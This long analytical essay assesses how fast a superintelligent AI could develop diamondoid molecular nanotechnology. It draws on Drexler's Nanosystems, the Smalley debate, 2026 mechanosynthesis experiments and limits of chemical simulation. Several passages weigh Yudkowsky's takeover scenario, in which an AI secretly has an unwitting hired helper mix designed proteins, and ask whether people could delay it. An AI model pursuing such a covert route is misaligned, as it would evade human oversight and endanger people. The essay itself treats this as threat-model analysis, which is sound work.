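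Gains from AI improving its own software might carry over to other fields, because the same general models already produce new results in mathematics and biology. A superintelligence could also apply its skill at designing experiments to any field, and it would know the chemical literature better than any chemist. But that literature lacks measurements of diamondoid machinery, and improving the software would not supply them.

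Nobody has measured a TasteVal multiplier for chemistry, but a calculation shows how much one might speed up nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology needs ten generations of machines, each taking six months, split equally between experiments and making parts. An AI that was 2.3 times as efficient with experiments would cut the total from five years to about 3.6. Even if its judgement were so good that it needed no experiments, making the parts would still take two and a half years.

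## Whether the proposed machines are physically possible

No AI can build a machine that the laws of physics rule out, and people argued for more than thirty years about whether those laws rule out molecular assemblers. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that a machine can build things by mechanically placing atoms where a designer wants them, on a very small scale and at very low temperatures. People often confuse this with the separate question of whether such machines could build more of themselves and do anything better than living cells, which nobody can answer yet.

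### What *Nanosystems* calculates

The theoretical case rests mainly on Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which grew partly out of his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. Drexler wanted to find out whether molecular machines would fail for basic physical reasons. Heat might shake a tool away from its target, heat or radiation might break the machine's bonds, and friction might make it overheat.

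An arm that holds a tool behaves roughly like a spring. Heat pushes the tip of the arm around by a typical distance σ (sigma):

σ = √(kT ÷ kₛ)

Here *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *kₛ* is the arm's stiffness in newtons per metre. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 gives a typical displacement of 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A single bond between two carbon atoms has a stiffness of about 440, so a thick arm of diamond-like material could have a stiffness well above 10.

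Large displacements quickly become very rare as stiffness increases. The table shows how often the tip would be more than half a bond length (0.077 nanometres) out of place in any one direction.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of being half a bond length out of place |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 11 million |
| 40 | 0.010 | 1 in 26 trillion |

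But the tool tip and the object under construction also bend. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore tells designers to account for the stiffness of everything between the tool and the workpiece. If the arm, the tip and the workpiece each had a stiffness of 40, the combination would have a stiffness of only 13, and the chance of error would rise to about 1 in 80,000. The chance would be higher still for a half-built object with a thin, floppy part.

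Drexler designed an arm 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he calculated that, at room temperature in a vacuum, it might attach a molecular fragment to the wrong end of a double bond only once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At a million operations a second, that is one mistake about every 32 years. The estimate covers positioning errors, so it is useful only if a correctly positioned tool produces the intended reaction.

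Friction limits how fast the machines can run. Smalley supposed that an assembler would place a billion atoms a second. Drexler and his colleagues replied that *Nanosystems* assumed a million a second, and that diamondoid machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

Some critics consider friction and cooling the weakest part of the book. They point out that Drexler mostly analysed parts one at a time, whereas a complete machine can vibrate and lose energy in more ways. They also argue that his figures for a mechanical computer are unrealistically close to the limits set by quantum mechanics. If they are right, the machines would have to run more slowly, since slower parts generally lose less energy in each operation. That would weaken the forecasts of very fast production but not make the machines impossible.

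### What it leaves undesigned

*Nanosystems* does not contain a blueprint for an assembler. Its proposed arm has about four million atoms in 49 parts, not counting the base, controls and power supply. Drexler did not specify where every atom goes or how to build the first arm.

His desktop factory is at a similar stage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes how it would take in small organic molecules in a solution and assemble them into a product in ten stages. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, which later tried to fill in the details, says that many authors had considered one or more of the necessary steps but none had described a complete factory.

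Drexler planned the route to the factory by working backwards from the finished system. The route starts either with molecular blocks that assemble themselves in a liquid or with small pieces that a microscope puts in place. These lead to simple machines that work in liquid, and then to diamondoid machines in a sealed, unreactive environment. The final chapter discusses what would determine the development time.

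Exploratory engineering of this kind can show that a design breaks no known physical law, but not that anyone can build it or that every part works as calculated. Supporters accept this. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* says "a great many technical challenges" must be overcome before anyone can demonstrate that the idea is feasible.

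### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, a chemist who had helped to discover a new form of carbon, thought basic chemistry made the idea unworkable. He gave his reasons in the Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). Its subheading gives "never" as the "simple answer" to how soon such robots would arrive.

In a chemical reaction, the atoms near the new bond also shift and affect the result. Smalley concluded that an assembler would need to control all of them at once, with a separate finger for each. His "fat fingers" objection was that the fingers would be made of atoms too, so too few would fit around a spot about a nanometre wide. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it, and the finger often could not release it in the right place.

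Drexler and his colleagues answered that their proposal had no such fingers. One of the two reacting molecules sits on a surface and the other on the end of a single tool. The neighbouring atoms need no fingers because their own bonds hold them in place. Stickiness is a problem for some reactions, but a designer can choose others. Ribosomes already build proteins without either problem, so neither problem can be universal.

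The two men then exchanged letters, which appeared together in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. An illustration in the article shows how a tool might release carbon. The tool would press the carbon onto the target, twist by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds between the carbon and the tool, and pull away to break the other.

Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, could do precise chemistry. But he said enzymes work only in water, where they cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials used in modern technology. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

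Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, and atoms fixed around the reaction site would influence the reaction as an enzyme does. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or make something else. In his final letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction, but not the intended one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

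Smalley was wrong that controlled synthesis requires water. Chemists were already making diamond films and silicon crystals without it, and some enzymes work in other liquids. Drexler wrote in a 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. Smalley had also spent much of the debate attacking fingers that Drexler had never proposed. Soft Machines' *If biology is so smart* notes that Smalley's two phrases still became shorthand for the scientific case against molecular nanotechnology.

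But Smalley's last point was a good one, and Drexler did not really answer it. Holding a molecule in the right place prevents it from reacting somewhere else, but it can still react in the wrong way. Smalley was asking which reactions would work, and Drexler replied by describing how a factory would be organised. Neither could point to an experiment in which a machine had repeatedly built a carbon structure this way.

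### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has now done such experiments. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers.

The company uses a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one reveals individual atoms by moving a sharp needle across a surface and measuring the tiny electric current between the two. Researchers have used these needles to move atoms since about 1990, but they usually do not know exactly how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged, so the same operation can give different results.

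Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, dealt with this by reversing the usual arrangement. Their probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat top, and the sharp points are molecules standing on a silicon surface below it. Each molecule can image the flat top, where the building takes place, and react with it. Because the molecules have a known structure, the researchers know what is on both sides of the reaction. They can get a fresh point by moving to another molecule.

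Each molecule has a rigid cage and three legs that attach it to the surface. Two carbon atoms sit on top, capped by an iodine atom. The researchers used a voltage to remove the iodine, which left the carbon highly reactive. They then switched the voltage off and brought the carbon towards a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt, until the hydrogen transferred to the carbon. This worked in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 K (about −269 °C).

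In their calculations, the hydrogen needs about 1.2 electronvolts of energy to cross when the two sides are far apart, and it would practically never get that much from heat at that temperature. This barrier shrinks to nothing as the sides come together. Pushing is therefore enough for this reaction, although Smalley had compared the idea to making two people fall in love by pushing them together.

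Building also requires adding atoms. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 K. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the probe to expose two reactive silicon atoms. Then they pressed a molecule carrying a carbon pair against this spot and pulled the molecule away. The carbon pair stayed on the silicon, and its free end swung down and bonded to the second silicon atom.

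They repeated the operation to make a small pattern of two chains with four carbon atoms each.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four steps would succeed in a row about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X, and the pairs they placed stayed intact for days to weeks. In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) described a redesigned tool that removed silicon atoms in all 100 attempts at 77 K (−196 °C) and could pick up stray atoms.

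In the most common known failure in the May experiments, the carbon took a nearby hydrogen atom instead of bonding where it should. This happened in 9 of 351 attempts. In the hardest step, the tool or the new chain sometimes seems to have bonded to the neighbouring chain. There were only 32 attempts at this step, so its lower success rate could be partly due to chance. But if crowding does cause errors, it will be a serious problem for solid objects, in which nearly every atom has close neighbours.

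### What the experiments settle

The experiments settle the argument about fingers by showing that a machine can make and break chosen bonds by mechanical motion, without water, enzymes or a voltage during the reaction. But Smalley's "very, very short list" still fairly describes what CBN can do. Its tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, place carbon pairs and lengthen those pairs once. Building a useful diamondoid machine would take many more operations, including ones that work at edges, in corners and inside cavities.

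Temperature is another gap. An arm of the same stiffness shakes up to nine times as much at room temperature as at 4 K, and unwanted reactions increase far more. Atoms vibrate roughly ten trillion times a second, and each vibration gives them a chance to rearrange. Suppose a half-built structure needs 0.5 electronvolts to collapse into a different shape, about a tenth of the energy needed to break the bond between CBN's tool and its carbon. It would last more than a trillion years at 77 K but about 25 millionths of a second at room temperature. Finished diamond is stable at room temperature, so this is mainly a problem for reactive tools and unfinished surfaces. Designers could keep the factory cold, but then it would need refrigeration.

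CBN has not made a solid three-dimensional part either. Its chains are one atom wide and attached to silicon at both ends, whereas each carbon atom in diamond bonds to four neighbours in a rigid framework. Cowie and colleagues say their method could lead to three-dimensional carbon structures.

The largest step is going from placing atoms to making machines that build machines. Nothing CBN has built can move. Its microscope is an ordinary large instrument, chemists make its molecular tools in flasks, and technicians etch its probes and heat them to 1,200 °C. A self-replicating system would have to make all of this equipment or do without it.

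### Errors and speed

A 93 per cent success rate is impressive for a single reaction but far too low for building a machine. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 per cent. At two carbon atoms per step, building a flawless 200-atom object would take about 1,400 attempts on average.

An assembler with a billion atoms would take 500 million steps to build at two atoms per step. To have an even chance of finishing without an error, the builder could fail no more than about once in 700 million steps, a failure rate 50 million times lower than the present one.

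Finding and repairing mistakes would be much easier than avoiding them all. The microscope already shows the result of each step. If every failed step took ten more steps to repair, and the repairs always worked, the total work would rise by only 70 per cent. But almost every mistake would have to be repairable. If one mistake in a hundred were permanent, an object that took 100 steps would be perfect 93 per cent of the time, while one that took 10,000 steps would be perfect only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Drexler's designs include spare parts so that a few defects would not stop the system. This helps with a finished factory but less with the first small machine, which has few parts to spare.

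Speed is an equally large problem. A single tool that placed two carbon atoms every second would need about 16 years to place a billion atoms. The real experiments are slower, because the researchers take an image after each small movement. If placing each pair of atoms took ten minutes, the same job would take about 9,500 years.

A million tools, each making one placement a second, could finish the job in about eight minutes. They would need a million working positions and some way to control them all and check their results. In CBN's method, each molecule delivers only one carbon pair, so the job would use up 500 million molecules unless someone found a way to reload them. Self-replication could eventually supply the extra tools, but only after the first set had been built another way.

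An AI could help with much of this by designing better tools, recognising errors in the images and running many microscopes at once. The two sums show that going from the 2026 experiments to a first assembler would take huge improvements in both accuracy and speed. They don't rule out assemblers, since cells build large molecules quickly by using many ribosomes and correcting many of their errors.

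### Would they outperform living cells?

Bacteria already copy themselves, so an AI would gain little from inventing diamondoid replicators unless they could do something that modified bacteria could not.

Yudkowsky argues that the machines are possible, starting from the strength of chemical bonds. A protein is a chain with strong bonds along its length, but the forces that hold the folded chain in shape are mostly weaker. He has compared the forces that hold cell membranes together to "static cling". In diamond, strong bonds connect every atom to its neighbours. Yudkowsky therefore expects that bacteria-sized machines could be far tougher than any cell and easily tear cells apart.

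Critics reply that he exaggerates the weakness of living things. Proteins have strong bonds too, and many can fold back into shape after heat unfolds them. Organisms also make hard materials, such as the silica shells of some algae. The critics agree that a solid diamond part would be stronger than a protein, but they doubt that a self-replicating machine mainly needs strength.

One of their objections concerns catalysis, the speeding up of chosen reactions. An enzyme grips a molecule, changes shape and lets go, which a stiff piece of diamond cannot do. Drexler answers that a machine can push reactive molecules together instead, and CBN has now shown this working. But CBN's reactive molecules come from a chemistry laboratory, while a machine operating on its own would have to make them from whatever was around it. The critics think it would need enzymes, water and ribosomes to do that, in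 which case the diamond machinery would be a resource-intensive addition to an ordinary cell.

Critics also argue that diamond machinery would use too much energy. Making diamond does not itself take an unusual amount. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes about 395 kilojoules for every 12 grams of carbon, less than the roughly 467 needed to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar, as plants do. The extra energy would go into making reactive ingredients and protecting them from air and water. Starting from free pairs of carbon atoms, an extreme case, would roughly double the energy needed. Keeping a vacuum inside a tiny machine could add much more, because the machine would have to bring in material constantly without letting gas leak in. Nobody has built a pump that small, so the amount is hard to estimate.

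Materials could also limit growth. Algae often stop multiplying when they run out of iron, and a machine that needed a rarer element would run out sooner. Carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen are available from air and water, but CBN's tool for placing carbon also contains germanium and iodine. Reusable tools would need only small amounts of such elements. Recycling diamond parts is harder. A cell can break down a damaged protein and reuse the pieces, but diamond is very difficult to take apart at ordinary temperatures, so a machine that built a diamond part wrongly might be unable to reuse the material.

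Fast copying would not give assemblers much of an advantage over bacteria either. With plenty of ordinary food, *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, and Drexler estimated that an assembler would take 17 minutes to copy itself under perfect conditions.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that engineers often beat evolution at a particular task. Solar panels turn about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store only one or two per cent of it as chemical energy. But solar panels can't reproduce as crops do, so people have to make them in factories, from purified silicon and with a lot of equipment. Diamondoid machines might likewise be much better than cells at computing, cutting or working at high temperatures, but much worse at sustaining and copying themselves with what they find in nature.

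The critics' objections are therefore strongest against Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria", which would have to find their own materials and energy outdoors. They apply much less to the factory in *Nanosystems*, which could use external pumps, power and purified chemicals. The objection that dry parts would clump together mostly concerns loose parts, and Drexler's would run on axles and rails. An AI could also grow bulk material with modified microbes and use stiff machines only for products that cells cannot make. But an AI that could build such a factory but not the bacteria would still depend on ordinary industry for pumps, power and chemicals until it could make those too.

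## How much could be worked out without experiments

An AI might design a molecular machine in days, and need to build it only once, if it could calculate exactly how every part would behave. If it had to make and test each part, the work would take months or years, however fast the AI thought. Much of the difference between the shortest forecasts and the others therefore depends on how well anyone can predict chemistry from known physics.

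The Schrödinger equation, which dates from 1926, describes how electrons and atomic nuclei behave in ordinary molecules. This physics is undisputed, but the equation is difficult to solve.

### Why molecules are hard to calculate

Electrons repel one another, so working out where one is likely to be means considering all the others at the same time. Suppose a chemist divides the space around a molecule into a coarse grid with ten points in each direction. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each point in the grid. Two electrons take a million, one for each pair of positions. A water molecule, with ten electrons, would take 10³⁰ numbers. The smallest unit of table salt, with 28 electrons, would take 10⁸⁴, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

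Chemists therefore use approximations. Coupled cluster theory, the most accurate one in common use, accounts for how small groups of electrons avoid one another. Its computing time grows roughly as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128. Density functional theory is faster because it works with the overall density of the electrons and estimates how they affect one another. Its computing time grows roughly as the third power, so doubling the size multiplies the time by eight.

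The table is based on the assumptions that each method takes one minute for ten atoms and that each added atom doubles the time needed for an exact solution.

| Atoms | Density functional theory | Coupled cluster theory | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 20 | 8 minutes | 2 hours | 17 hours |
| 100 | 17 hours | 19 years | 2 × 10²¹ years |
| 1,000 | 1.9 years | 190 million years | 10²⁹² years |

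The number of atoms that can be simulated grows much more slowly than computing power. With a million times as much computing power, density functional theory could handle 100 times as many atoms, and coupled cluster theory about seven times as many. The exact method could handle only 20 more atoms than before. More chips alone would not overcome this, so an AI would need better methods.

Better methods may well exist. Chemists already have versions of coupled cluster theory that leave out the weak effects between distant electrons, and the computation these versions require grows much more slowly with the size of the molecule. Chemists also routinely apply the theory to molecules of a few dozen atoms, about as many as take a direct part in one step of mechanosynthesis. The steep growth in computation is a bigger problem for simulating a whole machine than for checking a single reaction.

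Simulating motion takes still more computation, because atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Following a protein for a thousandth of a second, the time many proteins need to fold, takes a trillion steps. At one second of computing per step, that would take about 32,000 years.

### Small errors, large consequences

Before a reaction can happen, the molecules need enough energy to get over a barrier. If heat supplies the energy, the rate of the reaction is proportional to:

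e^(−E ÷ kT)

Here *E* is the height of the barrier, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Because *E* is in the exponent, a small error in *E* causes a large error in the rate.

| Error in the barrier (electronvolts) | Error in the rate at room temperature | Error in the rate at 77 K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3-fold | 90-fold |
| 0.1 | 48-fold | 3.5-million-fold |
| 0.3 | 110,000-fold | 4 × 10¹⁹-fold |

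An error of 0.1 electronvolts is only about 2 per cent of the energy of a strong chemical bond, and density functional calculations are often wrong by at least that much.

Errors of this size do little harm if the intended reaction is much easier than any other. Suppose heat alone decided between two reactions. A flawless billion-atom assembler allows about one failure in 700 million steps. To meet that limit at room temperature, the barrier to the wrong reaction would have to be about 0.53 electronvolts higher than the barrier to the right one. A designer whose calculations might be off by 0.1 electronvolts could look for reactions with a gap of 0.63. Imperfect calculations therefore don't rule out designing on paper, but they leave fewer reactions that a designer can trust. Smalley had already predicted that there would be very few.

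### Faster models of atomic forces

By 2026 machine learning had improved the speed of these calculations much more than their accuracy. Researchers run millions of quantum calculations and train a model on the results. The model can then estimate the energy of a new arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom without solving the equations again. The developers of UMA, one of the leading models, trained its small version on about 500 million structures, according to *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026).

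*FragmentFlow* (2026) reports that UMA takes seconds to calculate energies that take several hours by the traditional method, and that the two closely agree on a standard set of reactions. Running 10,000 calculations one after another would take more than three years at three hours each, but about 14 hours at five seconds each. An AI could now explore far more candidate tools and reactions than Drexler could in 1992.

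The models are less dependable on unfamiliar problems. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several of them with density functional theory. In a test of how easily the gap left by a missing sulphur atom moves through a material, the best model put the energy barrier to this movement about 0.3 electronvolts too low. That error would make the predicted rate at room temperature about 110,000 times too high. None of the models was accurate enough in every case.

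As a remedy, that paper also suggests using a general model to propose likely arrangements of atoms, running slower calculations on those, and training a specialised model on the results. An AI could do this without a laboratory. But a model trained only on density functional calculations will share their errors, even if it matches their results perfectly. Correcting those errors requires better calculations or measurements.

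### Twenty years of calculating diamond

In the 2000s, Freitas and Merkle led a project that tried to design diamond mechanosynthesis mainly by calculation. They hoped to assemble structures with many tools at once by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. A computational physicist investigated the project in 2023 and found that all its publications were theoretical.

One of the papers studied a tool that would hold a pair of carbon atoms on two germanium atoms, press the pair onto diamond and pull away. Calculations showed that the carbon would readily bond to the diamond. But leaving the pair on the diamond took more energy than pulling it off again, and the tool failed four times out of five in simulations of the motion. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the tool worked every time. The investigator doubted the later result, and without an experiment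 nobody could tell which was right.

The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. The atoms on a diamond surface are extremely difficult to image, so the team could not have seen whether a tool had worked. Nobody could have predicted this problem from calculations about the tool, because it concerned the microscope. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

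The investigator concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis had more or less stopped. The physicist guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years at the existing pace, if it was possible at all. This outlook was too pessimistic about the first steps. Freitas, Merkle and colleagues received a patent on mechanosynthesis the same year, and by May 2026 their company, CBN, was reliably placing carbon pairs, though on silicon rather than diamond. The investigator also wrote that good simulations could take days or weeks on a supercomputer, but fewer of them take that long now.

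The prediction that theory would not make experiments unnecessary has been more accurate. But the investigator set aside the possibility of runaway improvement in AI, so the 60-year guess is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

### A tool that worked half the time

The best recent evidence comes from CBN's June 2026 paper, in which Blue and colleagues used a molecular tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms on a single germanium atom. They pressed the tool against bare silicon until the carbon bonded to the surface, then pulled the tool away.

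The tool would leave its carbon on the silicon if the bond between the germanium and the carbon broke, but would keep it if the new bond between the carbon and the silicon broke instead. They calculated that breaking the germanium–carbon bond takes 5.213 electronvolts and breaking the carbon–silicon bond takes 5.184. The difference of about 0.03 electronvolts, or half a per cent, was too small, and their model too simplified, for a reliable prediction.

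The carbon could also pull a silicon atom out of the surface. A surface silicon atom has three bonds to its neighbours, and each takes 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts to break. Breaking all three at once would take more energy than breaking either carbon bond, but the three can break one after another. The result therefore depends on exactly how the atoms move, which a comparison of bond strengths leaves out.

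In the experiment, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. In many of the others it removed a silicon atom. At 54 per cent, an attempt to build a structure that needed five placements would succeed less than one time in twenty.

Blue and colleagues then designed a tool specifically for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of the tool's own bond to 5.488 electronvolts, about 0.3 more than the carbon-silicon bond. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 K and 100 at 77 K. They had also shortened the tool's legs so that it would attach to the surface in fewer ways, but they credit the improvement to replacing the germanium atom.

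Sceptics can point out that the researchers learned how the first tool would behave by trying it, not from the calculation. People who expect AI to need few experiments can reply that Blue and colleagues did not have to test hundreds of variants to get the second tool, because they understood which bond to strengthen. A more careful designer might also have rejected the first tool without testing it, since the calculation showed that the two bonds were almost equally strong.

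But the second tool solved the easier problem of removing silicon, which only requires the tool to keep hold of its carbon. To place carbon, a tool must release it at the right moment. CBN achieved this release in its May experiments by preparing the surface differently.

When the researchers removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows on the surface, the remaining atoms sometimes rearranged into new pairs. Simulations of the resulting structures matched the images, but explaining an image afterwards is easier than predicting every rearrangement in advance.

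Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. To show by testing alone that a tool fails less than once in a million attempts, researchers would need about three million attempts without a failure. An AI would have to rely partly on calculation to be confident of such low rates, and it would need experiments to find out whether its calculations had left anything out.

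### What happened with proteins

Sceptics once made a similar argument about proteins. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Computer scientists had also proved that even simplified versions of finding the best shape belong to a class of problems with no known efficient solution.

In a reply to the critical essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 he considered protein structure prediction the least likely step on the path to nanotechnology. He therefore argued only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of special proteins, chosen because they were easy to predict. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 did far more than that without being a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that the sceptics' way of reasoning would have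 led them to call AlphaFold impossible.

He is right that a problem can be hard in general without being hard in the cases that matter. The mathematical result concerns the hardest possible chains, while evolution favours proteins that fold reliably. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's final shape from patterns it learned from known proteins, so it does not have to simulate a trillion steps of folding.

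It could learn those patterns only because experimenters had already measured more than 100,000 structures. A skeptic in 2008 would have been wrong to say that folding was impossible to predict, but right to say that predicting it would take a great many measurements. Researchers could calculate the missing data on diamondoid machines, though the calculations would introduce errors.

Predicting a structure is also easier than designing a machine. *Contra EY*, a 2022 essay that disputes Yudkowsky's scenario, objected that AlphaFold predicted only one stable shape for each protein, although proteins move, and ignored the other molecules they bind to. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 addressed much of the second objection by predicting how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules. It still predicts a protein's shape much better than how the protein moves or what it does.

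In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, had designed small proteins to bind to five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of the 322 designs (about 11 per cent) bound. Eighteen of the successes were for a single target, and another target had only one.

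凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out that this is below the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. A fair comparison would need the same targets, though. GPT-6 did much better when it changed part of a working protein. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70 per cent of the new versions bound (128 of 182).

At an 11 per cent success rate, someone who can test about 26 designs at once has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. But if a device needed five new proteins and the AI sent only one design for each, all five would bind about once in 65,000 tries.

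This is a problem for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a hired helper mixes the proteins without knowing what they are for. The helper could not pick out the few that worked, so the AI would need better predictions or a laboratory that measured the results. The proteins would also have to do more than bind. In the 2008 version of the scenario, the finished machine might take its instructions from patterns of sound, and nobody has designed proteins that do anything close to that.

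### Could a design work the first time?

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* accepts that an AI could be far more intelligent than people and learn from much less data, but argues that it would still need good laboratories. Engineers can often design a new circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have thoroughly tested the chips on it. Nanomachines have no parts that have been tested like this. The essay adds that an AI could not easily gather the data in secret, since experiments on other subjects would reveal little about nanomachines. It concludes that people could probably delay the technology by years if they wanted to.

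*Contra EY* predicts from historical examples that an AI would need at least 30 years to do without human workers. One example is Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna produced the first batch 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but the vaccine built on decades of research. Scientists made the first synthetic mRNA in 1984, and it took another 36 years to get to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine.

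The distinction between new technology and improvements to old technology is sound, but the 30-year figure is unsound because it includes long periods when few people were working on the problem, or when they lacked money or suitable materials. Only a small part of those decades was spent waiting for necessary experiments.

Defenders of the fast view reply that engineers rarely need exact predictions. In the discussion under *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, one of them quotes Drexler's point in *Radical Abundance* that people built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses. Aircraft wings seldom break because engineers make them stronger than their calculations require. Engineers also avoid what they can't predict. Nobody can calculate the swirls of water inside a pipe, but pipes still deliver water. An AI could likewise choose stiff parts, clean sealed spaces and reactions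 that are easy to calculate.

This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would have to simulate everything exactly. It also fits the strongest results so far, since GPT-6 did best when it stayed close to proteins that already worked. But a designer must know where to put the safety margin. A commenter on *Contra EY* supposed that the energy needed to break a carbon bond might vary by 5 per cent, and suggested a machine could apply 10 per cent more energy.

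Pulling harder works if only one bond can break. CBN's first tool had two carbon bonds in a row whose strengths differed by half a per cent, so pulling harder would not have determined which one broke. The second tool's own bond had an extra 0.3 electronvolts of strength, which provided the useful margin.

### How few experiments might be enough

Defenders also point out that nobody has shown how few experiments an ideal designer would need, and the critics have not answered this. The critics mostly describe what existing methods cannot calculate, or how long people took to develop other technologies. Neither establishes a minimum for a superintelligence, which might find better approximations, notice patterns in old data that people had missed, or choose a design that avoids the difficult chemistry.

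One defender imagined 10,000 of the best engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think. They could use 10³⁰ computer operations, which would take the fastest supercomputers about 30,000 years, but they could not run any useful experiments. The defender guessed they would have about a 40 per cent chance of designing working nanotechnology.

The head of a company that works on molecular nanotechnology said there would be no chance of developing it without experiments, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The comparison is unfair because the laws of physics determine how a given set of atoms will react, but they don't help anyone guess what number a stranger has chosen.

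The executive's better argument was that the team could not tell whether its new approximation was correct. It could check the approximation against published results, but some of those are wrong, and many different approximations might fit the rest equally well. More accurate calculations on small systems would help the team choose between them.

Some facts also cannot be calculated from physical laws alone, such as whether a particular sample is contaminated or which way a tool has landed on a surface. CBN's researchers have to look through the microscope to find tools that are standing upright. These observations can be quick, but an AI without a laboratory could not make them.

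But the lack of a known minimum does not favour the defenders, because a forecast of a week depends on an ideal designer being able to manage with almost no experiments, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

The number of rounds of testing matters more than the number of experiments. Suppose a device has 50 new parts, and the AI can make and test them all at the same time. After each round, it redesigns the parts that failed, and each new version is as likely to work as the last.

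| Chance that each design works | Chance that all 50 work the first time | Rounds needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a quadrillion | 10 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 3 |
| 99% | 61% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1 |

An AI that gets each of a design's many parts right 90 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail on its first attempt, but would probably succeed within three rounds of testing. So the critics can be right that nobody will design nanotechnology in one attempt, even if an AI needs far fewer experiments than people would.

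The calculation assumes that the AI can test each part separately and find out why it failed. It also covers only one generation of machines. Ten generations with three rounds each would take 30 rounds, which is about three months if each round takes three days, or two and a half years if each takes a month.

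## How fast experiments could be run and factories built

Thirty rounds of testing take about three months if each round lasts three days, and two and a half years if each lasts a month. Most of that time is spent handling materials and equipment. An AI could shorten each round with better equipment and run more tests per round with more equipment, but it would still have to wait for results before planning tests that depend on them.

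### What extra equipment can speed up

Suppose a project needs 1,000 tests, each taking one day on a microscope. The table shows how long the project takes for different numbers of microscopes, and how that changes with how much the tests depend on one another.

| Microscopes | No test depends on another | Ten rounds of 100 tests | Every test depends on the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
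| 10 | 100 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 100 | 10 days | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 10 days | 1,000 days |

Mechanosynthesis involves all three kinds of test. Chemists can compare a hundred candidate tools at once, but they can't test how to lengthen a carbon chain until they have one.

Working in parallel could still save a lot of time. In 2007, Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators finished a computer study of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for making diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*. If each sequence needed four rounds of redesign and each round took three weeks, one team working on the sequences one at a time would need 15 years, while 65 teams working on one sequence each would need 12 weeks.

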